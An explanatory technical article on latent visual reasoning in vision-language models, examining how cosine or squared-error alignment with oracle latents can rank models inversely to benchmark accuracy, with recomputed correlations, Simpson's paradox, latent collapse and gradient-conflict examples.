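# When a training signal is used as a quality metric and points the wrong way: proxy inversion in the intermediate supervision of reasoning models

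## Intermediate supervision and how its loss became a quality score

Developers of reasoning models often add a second loss to train the states a model passes through before it answers, then use the value of that loss to measure how good those states are. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five vision-language models this way. The models whose states matched their reference vectors more closely tended to be less accurate, with a Pearson correlation of −0.94 between closeness of match and accuracy.

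A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Intermediate supervision trains it on states or steps between the input and the answer, which adds a term called an auxiliary loss to the training loss. The target is what the developer wants, here correct answers. The auxiliary loss is a training proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise because they expect this to raise the target. A proxy inversion occurs when proxy and target are negatively related across the models being compared, or across the checkpoints (saved stages) of one training run.

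### One question, from image to answer

For example, a model might be given a photograph of a crowded street and the question "What colour is the umbrella next to the bicycle?", with the options (A) red, (B) blue, (C) green and (D) yellow. The umbrella is blue. A network called a vision encoder divides the photograph into a grid of small patches and produces one vector, or embedding, for each. A projector then maps these embeddings into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model receives a sequence of hundreds or thousands of image vectors, followed by vectors for the words of the question.

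Each layer of the model computes a vector, called a hidden state, at every position in the sequence. In the model that Zhang and colleagues used, which has about three billion parameters, a hidden state is a list of 2,048 numbers. The language-modelling head converts the last layer's hidden state into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The usual training loss, next-token cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, regardless of how the model arrived at that probability. If the correct token is "B" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.9, it is 0.11.

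A model that reasons in words might write "the umbrella is to the left of the bicycle" before it answers. Latent visual reasoning replaces some of this writing with vectors. When the model produces a special opening marker, its hidden state skips the head and becomes the input at the next position. A vector fed back in this way is called a latent token. After a fixed number of steps, typically 4 to 16, a closing marker returns the model to ordinary text, and it writes its answer, "B". The latent tokens are meant to hold details of the umbrella and its surroundings that a sentence would lose.

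### The joint loss and its two scores

So far nothing fixes what a latent token should contain. Developers fix it with a reference vector, the oracle latent, which for the umbrella question could be the embedding of a patch that shows the umbrella. The model then trains on a joint loss:

L = L_CE + λ · MSE(h_t, v_t)

L_CE is the cross-entropy on the text, h_t is the hidden state at latent position t, and v_t is the oracle latent for that position. MSE is the mean squared error between h_t and v_t, averaged over the latent positions, and λ is the weight on the MSE term. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.1. Other methods replace the squared error with 1 − cos(h_t, v_t). The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

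Suppose the oracle latent is (3, 4) and the model's latent is (4, 3). Each coordinate differs by 1, so the mean squared error is 1. The cosine is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96. If the model also gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the joint loss with λ = 0.1 is 0.105 + 0.1 = 0.205, or 0.105 + 0.004 = 0.109 in the cosine version. Now suppose the model's latent is (6, 8), which has the same direction as the oracle latent but twice the length. Its cosine is 1, but its mean squared error is 12.5. The first latent is closer to the oracle by mean squared error and the second is closer by cosine, so a claim that one is "better aligned" needs to specify the score.

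"Alignment score" here means how closely a latent token matches its oracle latent, measured by either cosine similarity (higher is closer) or squared error (lower is closer). The term is unrelated to the alignment of AI with human values.

### Training in two stages

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes the general recipe that most of these methods share. In the first stage, the model trains on the joint loss, usually under teacher forcing. At each latent position, it receives the earlier oracle latents as input and predicts the next one. Its own latents never enter the sequence, however poor they are, and it also learns to predict the words after the latent block from the oracle latents.

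In the second stage, the developers drop the alignment term, let the model run on its own latents (free running), and train on the text or the answer alone. Some keep plain cross-entropy, while others use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses to a question and training favours the ones that earn a reward, mainly for a correct answer.

An alignment score therefore depends on when it is measured. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) filled the first few latent positions with the target vectors and let the model generate the rest. Cosine similarity necessarily rose with the number of targets supplied, because each supplied position was identical to its target. With none supplied, the latents were only weakly aligned with their targets. A model can thus score high when targets are supplied but low at inference, when no targets are available.

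Where the methods differ most is in the choice of oracle latents:

- LVR, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Latent Visual Reasoning*, encodes the whole image and takes the embeddings of the patches inside an annotated box around the relevant region.
- Mirage, from Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Mental Imagery*, starts from a separate "helper image", such as a maze map with the correct path in red arrows, and averages its patch embeddings down to a few vectors, four by default.
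- Monet, from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, uses the hidden states of an earlier version of the model whose latents could attend to the helper image, and trains the final model to reproduce those states in every layer without that image.
- ILVR, from Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interleaved Latent Visual Reasoning with Selective Perceptual Modeling*, has a slowly updated copy of the model pick the eight helper-image features most similar to a summary of the question and the reasoning so far, afresh for each block of latents.

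LVR uses squared error and the other three use cosine. Monet also departs from teacher forcing by feeding the model its own latents during training, as Viveiros and colleagues point out.

### From loss to evidence

Most accuracy figures in this literature come from a few benchmarks. V*Bench has 191 multiple-choice questions about small details and relative positions in cluttered scenes. MMVP tests whether a model notices subtle differences between images. BLINK collects perception-heavy tasks such as counting, reassembling a jigsaw and judging spatial relations.

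According to Zhang and colleagues, the field uses alignment as both the training loss and the quality metric, assuming that a closer match means a more faithful latent and therefore a better answer. The original papers only partly support this description. Li and colleagues report benchmark accuracy but no separate alignment score, and Wang and colleagues judge Monet by accuracy and ablations (runs with one component removed). The papers more often use resemblance to the image to explain results than report it as a measurement. For instance, Li and colleagues attribute LVR's gain on MMVP to the model's reconstruction of the relevant visual content.

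The Mirage paper uses resemblance as evidence most clearly. After the second stage, no loss keeps the latents near the image embeddings, so Yang and colleagues asked whether the latents still carried visual content. They sampled 100 examples from each dataset and plotted the latents beside text and image embeddings with t-SNE, which flattens long vectors onto a plane while keeping near neighbours together. The latents formed a compact cloud just outside the image cluster and well away from the text. Yang and colleagues conclude that the latents "embody meaningful visual cues". Dong and colleagues instead use heatmaps as evidence, marking the image patches relevant to each latent in a navigation task and a robot task. In the caption, they describe the heatmaps as confirming "precise alignment" between the latents and the current step of reasoning.

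Both observations are weak evidence. We would expect a compact cloud near the image embeddings whether each latent encoded its own umbrella or all of them had only picked up the general character of image vectors. The heatmaps cover two chosen examples, and neither analysis tested whether changing a latent changed the answer. *LanteRn* (2026), which describes an LVR-like method from Viveiros's group, is more guarded. It states that the supervised objective "primarily encourages representational fidelity" and gives this as the reason for adding a second stage.

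### The case for supervising the latents

The designers have good reasons to train with this loss. Training on answers alone gives no direct guidance on what the intermediate states should be. Gradients from the text reach the latents, but Wang and colleagues observe that a model can lower its text loss by memorising the words that follow, without encoding anything useful in the latents. Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap. The standard method computes its objective only on text tokens, because a latent token has no probability distribution over a vocabulary. An alignment loss gives every latent position a full target vector, whereas the answer to the umbrella question provides only a single letter.

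The targets are also relevant to the answer. LVR trains on Visual CoT, a dataset of 438,000 question-answer pairs, each with a box around the region needed for the answer. Yang and colleagues checked their helper images by giving them to the model as ordinary input. After fine-tuning, the model solved nearly 100% of the problems in both of their maze tasks. A latent that faithfully reproduced such an image would contain most of what the answer requires.

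Accuracy results also provide evidence. On path planning, the harder maze task, Mirage scored 0.58 with both training stages and 0.52 without the alignment stage, compared with 0.47 for a model that reasoned only in words. Fine-tuning directly on the answers, with no written reasoning, beat all of these at 0.72, and adding latents raised that to 0.76. On V*Bench, LVR with eight latent steps scored 81.7%, compared with 79.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a difference of five questions. The gap on MMVP, 71.7% compared with 65.7%, is more persuasive.

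Jeon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain, in *Vision-aligned Latent Reasoning for Multi-modal Large Language Model*. They argue that visual information fades as a model's written reasoning grows longer, and that image-aligned latents before every step can restore it. They align the latents with reference vectors from separate vision encoders. On VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions over several views of a scene, ordinary fine-tuning reached 33.7%, alignment with one encoder 41.5%, and alignment with three 52.9%.

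All of this supports training with an alignment loss, but it doesn't yet support using the score as a metric. That would require evidence that, among models trained with such a loss, those with higher scores answer more questions correctly. Comparing models with and without the loss can't establish that. It also leaves open whether the gain comes through the latents, since both Viveiros and colleagues and *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) report signs of latent bypass, in which the model reaches its answer without depending on what the latents contain.

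### Uninformative, exhausted and inverted proxies

A proxy can fail in several ways, with different practical consequences. An uninformative proxy is unrelated to the target across the models being compared, so choosing the model with the best score is no better or worse than choosing at random.

Other proxies help up to a point and then stop. Dong and colleagues trained ILVR with five weights on its alignment loss and measured accuracy over three benchmarks combined:

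| Weight on the alignment loss | Combined accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.8 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 33.6 |

They conclude that larger weights over-constrain the latents. Accuracy did not fall steadily as the weight increased, since 10 did better than 2, and one of the three benchmarks had its best result at 10. The sweep also varied the pressure towards the oracle latents, not the alignment score that the latents reached. Still, none of the larger weights tested matched the overall accuracy at a weight of 1.

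Mirage gives a more severe example. Yang and colleagues warn that the alignment loss can take capacity away from answering the question, and a model that stopped after the alignment stage scored 0.21 on path planning, compared with 0.47 for the model that reasoned in words. Some of that gap is probably because the first model trained only on oracle latents and didn't use its own until inference.

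With an inverted proxy, higher scores tend to go with lower accuracy, so a developer who selects by score will tend to pick one of the weaker models. Inversion depends on which models are compared as well as on the score. If accuracy rises with the score up to a point and then falls, the proxy will look inverted when every model in the comparison is past that point. The same score could also rise with accuracy over the early checkpoints of one run but fall as accuracy rises across finished models. A negative correlation across models does not establish that raising any one model's score would lower its accuracy.

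## The experiment in which better alignment went with lower accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested whether alignment scores track accuracy by comparing five models that had learned their latents in different ways but were otherwise mostly alike. They started each one from Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, and trained it on Visual CoT, the dataset with a box around the region needed for each answer. The vision encoder and projector stayed frozen, so a given image patch had the same reference embedding in every model. All five models trained for 2,500 steps with the same learning rate, effective batch size (64) and random seed. Every alignment term had a weight of 0.1 while it was in use.

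### Five ways to train the latents

The baseline, LVR, follows the method of Li and colleagues and has a single block of latent tokens.

N-LVR adds random noise to the oracle latents that teacher forcing supplies as input, and leaves the targets clean. The model therefore predicts the next patch from slightly wrong versions of the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues intend this as a smoothness penalty, so that a small change in the input changes the latent only slightly.

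D-LVR starts as a copy of the baseline at step 1,500. The alignment weight is zero for the remaining 1,000 steps, so only the text loss trains the model.

The other two variants, P-LVR-2 and P-LVR-3, are progressive. P-LVR-2 has two latent blocks. The target for the first is a context box, the original box enlarged by a factor of 1.5, and the target for the second is the original box. In the street photograph, these would be the umbrella with some of its surroundings and then the umbrella alone. This order suits the example because finding the right umbrella means finding the bicycle first. P-LVR-3 adds a third block between these two. It has no reference vectors, only a small penalty that encourages variety among its latents.

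### The scores

Zhang and colleagues measured cosine similarity on examples from Visual CoT that they had kept out of training, and accuracy on the three benchmarks:

| Model | Cosine | V*Bench (%) | MMVP (%) | BLINK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 0.555 | 70.2 | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| N-LVR | 0.556 | 71.7 | 50.0 | 52.9 |
| D-LVR | 0.464 | 69.6 | 49.3 | 51.4 |
| P-LVR-2 | 0.777 | 57.1 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
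| P-LVR-3 | 0.769 | 57.1 | 48.0 | 48.5 |

The progressive models match their oracle latents far better than the baseline does on both measures. Their cosine similarity is about 0.77, compared with 0.555, and the progressive design cut the squared error from 3.79 to 1.55. Yet each progressive model answered 109 of the 191 V*Bench questions correctly, 25 fewer than the baseline. On 697 BLINK questions from five tasks, P-LVR-2 got about 42 fewer right than the baseline and P-LVR-3 about 34 fewer.

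The MMVP results add very little evidence. The best of the five models answers only six more of the 300 questions correctly than the worst. All five also score close to the 50% expected from guessing on two-option questions, so their accuracy has little room to fall. A result in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026) shows that a model can score 50% on MMVP while using almost no information from the image. The benchmark's questions come in 150 pairs, each built on two similar images with different correct answers. Park and colleagues retrained a larger LVR model so that image information could reach the answer only through the latents. It answered 50.0% of the individual questions correctly, but got both questions right in only one pair (0.7%). A model that gave the same answer to both images in every pair would score about the same.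 Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only by question, so their MMVP results can't distinguish weak perception from none.

### Recomputing the correlation

The headline figure of −0.94 is a Pearson correlation between the cosine column and the V*Bench column. The calculation multiplies each model's difference from the average cosine (0.624) by its difference from the average accuracy (65.14%).

| Model | Cosine minus average | Accuracy minus average | Product |
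|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | −0.069 | +5.06 | −0.35 |
| N-LVR | −0.068 | +6.56 | −0.45 |
| D-LVR | −0.160 | +4.46 | −0.71 |
| P-LVR-2 | +0.153 | −8.04 | −1.23 |
| P-LVR-3 | +0.145 | −8.04 | −1.16 |

The products add up to −3.90. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. The squared cosine distances sum to 0.0794 and the squared accuracy distances to 217.8, so the divisor is √(0.0794 × 217.8) = 4.16. The correlation is therefore −3.90 / 4.16 = −0.94, as published.

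The arithmetic is right, but it's less clear what the correlation supports, because the five points form two clusters rather than lying along a line. The three models with a single latent block have cosines between 0.46 and 0.56 and accuracies between 69.6% and 71.7%. The two progressive models both have cosines of about 0.77 and accuracies of about 57.1%. With the clusters this far apart, almost any quantity that is higher for one group than for the other will correlate strongly with accuracy. For example, a label that is 1 for the progressive models and 0 for the others correlates with V*Bench accuracy at −0.99, which is stronger than the correlation for cosine.

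Within the single-block cluster the relation is reversed, and accuracy tends to rise with alignment, with a correlation of +0.73. The paper doesn't report this correlation, which is calculated here from its published table. The three cosines average 0.525 and the three accuracies average 70.5%. The products of the paired deviations from these means are −0.009, +0.037 and +0.055, which sum to +0.083. Dividing by the square root of the product of the sums of squared deviations, √(0.00558 × 2.34) = 0.114, gives the correlation.

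Three models are too few to show whether alignment helps or hurts. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers give a correlation of at least 0.73, positive or negative, almost half the time. The three models gave 134, 137 and 133 correct answers, and three more from D-LVR would have made the correlation slightly negative. A difference of that size can arise without retraining. When Zhang and colleagues ran the unchanged P-LVR-2 on V*Bench again, it got three fewer questions right. On MMVP and BLINK the same three models give correlations of +0.91 and +0.97, but these are hardly independent support, because LVR and N-LVR have practically the same cosine. On every benchmark, the sign therefore depends on whether D-LVR does worse than the other two.

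The +0.73 does show that the −0.94 correlation comes from the difference between the progressive and single-block designs. The five models make ten pairs. In all six pairs that compare a progressive model with a single-block model, the model with the higher cosine has the lower V*Bench accuracy. In the three pairs of single-block models, the model with the higher cosine has the higher accuracy. The two progressive models are tied. Correlating ranks instead of raw values weakens the correlation from −0.94 to −0.56. Zhang and colleagues write that cosine ranks the variants "approximately backwards", which fits the contrast between the two designs but not the order within either.

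### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations. Its first example is a medical treatment that looks useless overall because half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated. But treated patients recover more often than untreated ones among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The difference disappears in the overall figures because women recover less often in this sample and make up most of the treated patients.

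*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives a closer parallel for continuous quantities such as cosine. In its example, patients on higher doses recover more often across the whole population, but higher doses go with less recovery among men and among women separately. Setting doses from the pooled trend would therefore harm patients.

A reversal of this kind requires the grouping to be related to both quantities. It is in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the progressive models tend to have higher cosine and lower accuracy. On V*Bench, the five models meet the formal definition of a reversal, which allows one group to show no association as long as another runs against the overall trend. They don't meet it on BLINK because, of the two progressive models, the one with the higher cosine is less accurate. The groups contain only three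 and two models, so these patterns are too unstable to count as findings in their own right.

Whether to trust the trend within groups over the pooled one depends on why the progressive models do worse. They may do worse for a reason unrelated to how well their latents match their targets, such as having more latent tokens before the answer. In that case the design is a confounder, and the pooled correlation isn't evidence about alignment itself. But the design might also lower accuracy by pulling the latents closer to their targets, which makes them lose something the answer needs. Comparing only models of the same design would then remove the effect we want to measure. Zhang and colleagues lean towards a different explanation, in which the loss changes accuracy through parameters that the latents share with the rest of the model. Five models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

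Earlier metrics of model quality have had the same problem. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analysed about 150 image classifiers from a competition to predict how well a network does on new data. One of their metrics, Alpha, describes the shape of the distribution of eigenvalues computed from a network's weights, and a lower value should mean a better network. In one of the contest's two tasks, this held among networks of the same depth, but when Martin and Mahoney pooled networks of different depths, Alpha rose with quality. A second metric, based on the size of the weights, also reversed, but it agreed with theory only when the networks were pooled. Each group had at least 18 networks, enough to show a trend within it.

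More data can also make an apparent reversal disappear. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions in a language model's hidden states that make it perform a task when a researcher adds them in. It tested whether two vectors for the same task, extracted with differently worded prompts, transfer better when their cosine is higher. An earlier analysis had found a Simpson's paradox, but it disappeared with 12 tasks. In one Llama model, the correlation within a task averaged +0.007 and ranged from −0.51 to +0.28 across tasks. The pooled trend arose because easy tasks had both high cosine and high transfer. Once the analysis accounted for the task, cosine explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variance in transfer. If Zhang and colleagues' experiment had a dozen models of each design, the slopes within the clusters could turn out just as flat.

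### The authors' defence

Zhang and colleagues describe a correlation over only five models as "necessarily descriptive", and they list the single base model and the single training dataset among their limitations. They support the result with a bootstrap confidence interval and the results on the other benchmarks.

A bootstrap estimates how much a result could have varied by chance by simulating the experiment many times. Here, each simulation kept each model's cosine but drew a new accuracy, as if the model had answered 191 new questions of similar difficulty. A model with a true accuracy of 57.1% might get 103 right in one simulation and 115 in the next. Zhang and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations and computed the correlation in each. The middle 95% of these correlations lay between −0.987 and −0.611.

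The inversion is almost certainly not due to a lucky or unlucky set of questions. V*Bench is small, and a single model's score has a standard error of more than three percentage points. But the 13-point gap between the baseline and the progressive models is about 2.7 times its standard error, even if we treat the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions.

The interval reflects only variation in the questions, because every simulation resamples them while keeping the same five trained models, with the same designs and seeds. A second training run of P-LVR-2 might have ended with a different cosine and accuracy, and a sixth design might have landed in the empty space between the clusters or well away from the line. Zhang and colleagues attribute the interval's width to the small number of models rather than to noise in each model's accuracy, but their procedure varies only that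 noise. They also conclude that the relationship is "well-determined as monotonic", meaning that accuracy only ever falls as cosine rises. In their table, however, cosine and accuracy rise together from D-LVR to LVR to N-LVR, and accuracy drops only after that.

Another common check is to recompute the correlation with one model removed at a time. Zhang and colleagues do this for a different correlation, between accuracy and how well a simple classifier can read the answer from the state that produces it. For the correlation between accuracy and cosine, the published figures give −0.90 or stronger whichever model is removed. But this check can't show how much the result depends on the two progressive models together, because whenever one is removed, the other is still there to keep the correlation negative. Removing both makes it positive.

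A conventional significance test would give a p-value of about 0.02, but it assumes that the five models are independent. D-LVR shares its first 1,500 training steps with the baseline, and the progressive variants differ only in the extra middle block, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of two designs than to a sample of five independent models.

BLINK supports the inverse relationship better than MMVP does. It has more than three times as many questions as V*Bench and tests other skills, and both progressive models lose accuracy on it too. Across the five models, accuracy correlates with cosine at −0.85 on BLINK and −0.79 on MMVP, but the MMVP figure comes from differences of a few questions near chance. The BLINK result makes it unlikely that progressive training damaged only the kind of visual search that V*Bench measures. Because it comes from the same five models, it doesn't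 show whether new models would follow the same pattern.

*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points over three random seeds for a seven-billion-parameter LVR model on each of five benchmarks, which did not include V*Bench. If smaller models are about as stable, seeds can't explain a gap of 13 points. Results seem to vary much more when another laboratory applies the method. Li and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter LVR model from the same Qwen family on Visual CoT, and with eight latent steps it scored 65.5% on V*Bench and 56.0% on MMVP. Zhang and colleagues' baseline scored 4.7 points higher on V*Bench and 6.3 points lower on MMVP. Both differences are larger than any among the three single-block models. Each of the five training runs took only 5 to 12 GPU-hours, so repeating the whole set with two or three more seeds would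 have taken little compute.

### What else differed between the designs

At test time the single-block models used 8 latent steps, while the progressive models used 16 per block, or 32 for P-LVR-2 and more for P-LVR-3. Existing results suggest that extra steps in one block do little harm. Li and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model scored 64.9%, 65.5% and 66.5% on V*Bench with 4, 8 and 16 steps. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* varied the number of steps in a finished model and found that average accuracy over four benchmarks moved by no more than 0.3 points between 2 and 20 steps, although accuracy on one benchmark fell by 4.2 points between 4 and 20 steps. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain a 13-point loss. But neither experiment went as far as 32 steps or used separate blocks, where an error in the first block carries over into the second. Testing a single-block model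 with 32 steps would have helped to separate the effect of length from the effect of staging.

The models also differed in training. P-LVR-2 has one alignment term for the context block and another for the target block, each with a weight of 0.1, so the alignment loss probably influenced its parameters more than the baseline's. The progressive models may also have seen fewer questions in 2,500 steps, because their examples are longer and the training code packs several examples into a sequence of limited length. No model in the experiment trained on the same questions without any alignment loss. D-LVR comes closest, but it trained with the loss for 1,500 steps before the loss was removed. Its final cosine was 0.09 below the baseline's, and it answered one fewer question correctly on V*Bench, one fewer on MMVP and about 14 fewer on BLINK. This is the only comparison in the experiment that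 changes how strongly the model is trained to match the oracle latents without also changing the blocks or the inputs, and it provides no evidence that less alignment improves accuracy.

The mismatch between the two measurements is harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues computed cosine under teacher forcing but measured accuracy with the models running freely. This probably inflates the cosine for the progressive models. The target box lies inside the context box, so when a model predicts the umbrella's patches, teacher forcing has just given it the correct embeddings of a region that contains them. At inference, the model has only its own predicted embeddings of that region.

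The size of this effect is unknown, because the published cosines are all teacher-forced. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* offers a partial guide for a single-block LVR model. When the model ran freely on Visual CoT, its latents had an average cosine of 0.29 with their targets. When the researchers supplied the first 8 of 16 target vectors, the average across all 16 rose to 0.66. The eight latents the model generated itself averaged only about 0.32, so a correct beginning barely improved what followed. A progressive model could gain much more from a correct context block, or just as little. Viveiros and colleagues also found that latents generated at inference lie rather far from their oracle latents in several other models.

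If the progressive models' latents matched their targets less well than the baseline's when the models ran freely, a free-running cosine would rank the two designs correctly. The problem would then be measuring alignment under teacher forcing, not alignment itself. If the progressive models' latents still matched better, the case against the alignment score would be much stronger.

### What the result establishes

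The main observation holds despite these confounds. Two trained models improved greatly on the quantity that their loss rewards, measured by both cosine and squared error, but did much worse on V*Bench and BLINK than a simpler model with the same base and data. This is enough to refute the assumption that a closer match guarantees a better answer, even without a correlation coefficient.

A developer choosing among these five models by cosine alone would have picked P-LVR-2, which got 28 fewer V*Bench questions right than N-LVR, the most accurate of the five. Choosing at random would have given an expected accuracy of 65.1%, eight points higher than choosing by cosine. Two clusters are too few to show how often the same method would lead to a poor choice among other sets of models.

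## How raising a proxy can lower the target

The five-model experiment shows that latents can move closer to their oracles while the answers get worse, but not why. The score may reward latents that contain nothing about the question. The auxiliary loss might also pull the parameters in a direction that hurts the main loss, or a change in training might raise the score and lower accuracy through a separate mechanism. Optimisation could also continue past the point where score and accuracy stop rising together. Zhang and colleagues published enough measurements to check parts of these explanations, but not enough to choose between them.

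### A constant vector can score well

A model that ignored the image and produced the same latent for every question could still have a high alignment score, because oracle latents tend to resemble one another. That latent would not help distinguish a blue umbrella from a red one.

Let v₁, …, v_N be the oracle latents, each scaled to length 1, and let s be the average cosine between two different ones. Let c be the constant latent, also of length 1. Its average cosine with the oracles is c · m, where m is the mean of the oracles. This is largest when c points in the same direction as m, and it then equals the length of m. The squared length is

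|m|² = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢ · vⱼ = (1/N²) [N + N(N − 1)s] = s + (1 − s)/N

because the N products of a vector with itself are each 1, and the other N(N − 1) average s. With hundreds of oracles the last term is negligible, so the best constant vector scores about √s. If s is 0.25, a latent with no information scores 0.5.

Viveiros and colleagues measured s for several published models on 300 held-out examples from Visual CoT. They also checked how often a generated latent's own oracle was the closest of all 300, or among the ten closest. The third column below shows the √s formula applied to their figures. The LanteRn and Monet rows describe the models before reinforcement learning.

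| Model | Similarity among oracles | Cosine of best constant | Similarity among generated latents | Own oracle closest (%) | Own oracle in top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| ILVR | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| LanteRn | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Monet | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Random ranking | – | – | – | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Raw cosines from different methods are not comparable, because a cosine of 0.9 would be very good for LVR but for Monet would be worse than a constant prediction.

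Except in Monet, the generated latents resemble each other far more than the oracles resemble each other, a pattern called latent collapse. For every model, a generated latent was closer to the latent for an unrelated question than to its own oracle in at least 99% of comparisons. The collapse isn't complete, because LVR's latents still contain a little information about the particular image. They matched the right oracle for about 10 of the 300 examples, where chance would give one.

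When LVR ran freely, the cosine between its latents and their oracles ranged from 0.430 to 0.495 over seven latent positions and averaged 0.47, almost exactly what the best constant would score. This match may be partly luck, because Viveiros and colleagues computed s on one long vector joining all of an example's positions, whereas these cosines are for single positions. Supplying the correct oracles for the first six positions raised the cosine at the seventh only from 0.430 to 0.478.

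*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* measured collapse by counting the directions that hold 90% of the variation in a set of vectors. On the BLINK benchmark, image embeddings needed 428 of 3,584 directions, and LVR's latents needed only 4. On Visual CoT, which LVR trained on, the counts were 404 and 51. Collapse was much more severe on BLINK, so a check on the training data alone would have understated it.

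Collapse can do more than make the score uninformative. Suppose each oracle has a part u that all oracles share and a part w that is specific to the question, at right angles to u and unrelated from one question to the next:

v = √s · u + √(1 − s) · w

A latent equal to u contains no information about the question and has a cosine score of √s. A latent equal to w contains everything specific to the question and scores √(1 − s). Cosine therefore ranks the uninformative latent higher whenever s exceeds 0.5. In LanteRn, s is 0.60, so the uninformative latent scores 0.77 and the informative one 0.63. In Monet, the scores are 0.98 and 0.20. In LVR, they are 0.47 and 0.88, so cosine ranks the two latents correctly.

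A latent with both parts would score better than a latent with only one, so the loss doesn't inherently favor collapse. But a model that can't predict w does best by leaving it out, because a wrong guess raises the loss more than no guess. The latent can then score fairly well without w, even if the answer depends on it.

*Bongard* (2026) found that a language model's hidden states all pointed in almost the same direction. The average cosine was 0.9949 between states that belonged together and 0.9929 between unrelated ones. If the second figure holds across the whole set, a constant vector would score about √0.9929 = 0.9964 on average, higher than the 0.9949 for a state's true partner. Nearly all the gradient from training on cosine would go toward making the states more parallel. Centring is a simple correction that removes the shared part by subtracting the mean vector before computing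 the cosine. With centred states, *Bongard* could match 72% to 99.6% of the pairs that came from the same encoded text, but 11% or fewer for most kinds of separately encoded pairs. The raw cosines did not show this difference.

Zhang and colleagues did not centre their cosines or report how similar their oracles are to one another. A constant vector could reach P-LVR-2's cosine of 0.777 only if s were about 0.60, far above the 0.22 that Viveiros and colleagues found for LVR. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size and the progressive variants add larger boxes as targets, but it suggests that a constant vector does not fully explain the higher cosine. Computing centred cosines on the five trained models would test this directly.

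### Gradients that start together and end opposed

An auxiliary loss can also lower accuracy by changing the parameters that produce the answer. Training moves the parameters θ a small step against the gradient of the loss. Write g_main and g_aux for the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses, and η for the step size. A step on the auxiliary loss alone changes the main loss like this:

L_main(θ − η g_aux) ≈ L_main(θ) − η (g_aux · g_main)

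A training step on the auxiliary loss helps the main task when the gradients of the two losses have a positive dot product, meaning the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, and hurts it when the angle is greater. The angle depends on the model's parameters θ, which change during training, so the same auxiliary loss can help early and hurt later.

A model with only two parameters, x and y, is enough to show this. Let the losses be

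L_main = ½[(x − 4)² + y²]

L_aux = ½[(x − 4)² + (y − 2)²]

Both losses are lowest at x = 4, but at different values of y. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradients are (−4, 0) and (−4, −2), with a dot product of 16, so an auxiliary step of size 0.01 lowers the main loss by about 0.16. With equal weights, training moves toward (4, 1). The gradients are at right angles about three quarters of the way to that point and increasingly opposed after that. At (4, 1) they are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and an auxiliary step of the same size raises the main loss by about 0.01.

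The table gives the main loss for three runs that differ only in the weight on the auxiliary loss:

| Auxiliary weight | Main loss after 50 steps | After 200 steps | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.93 | 0.144 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.109 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.485 | 0.5 |

At every stage, the run with the larger weight has the lower auxiliary loss. After 50 steps, the auxiliary loss ranks the three runs correctly. After 200 steps, the middle weight is best on the target, and by the end the correct ranking is fully reversed, even though the definitions of the two losses have not changed.

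Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, looked for this pattern in diffusion transformers, which learn to generate images by removing noise. REPA (representation alignment) adds a loss that rewards high cosine similarity between the generator's hidden features and those of DINOv2, a frozen image encoder. This loss is similar to those used for latent tokens. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of the REPA and denoising losses in one block of the network, over 960 images and at several noise levels.

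For lightly noised images, where the generator has to fill in fine detail, the gradients agreed slightly at first and clashed at the end:

| Training step | Cosine between gradients (noise level 0.10) |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | +0.07 |
| 200,000 | +0.06 |
| 300,000 | −0.01 |
| 400,000 | +0.01 |
| 500,000 | −0.04 |
| 600,000 | +0.04 |
| 4,000,000 | −0.49 |

Wang, Zhao and colleagues date the conflict from about step 400,000, but their measurements don't fix the date that precisely, because the cosine hovers around zero up to step 600,000 and the next measurement comes 3.4 million steps later. They think the conflict arises because DINOv2 learned to recognise objects, so its features leave out much of the fine texture that a generator eventually has to reproduce. One experiment supports the first half of this explanation. The early benefit was almost unchanged when they gave DINOv2 blurred images,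 so it must have come mainly from coarse structure.

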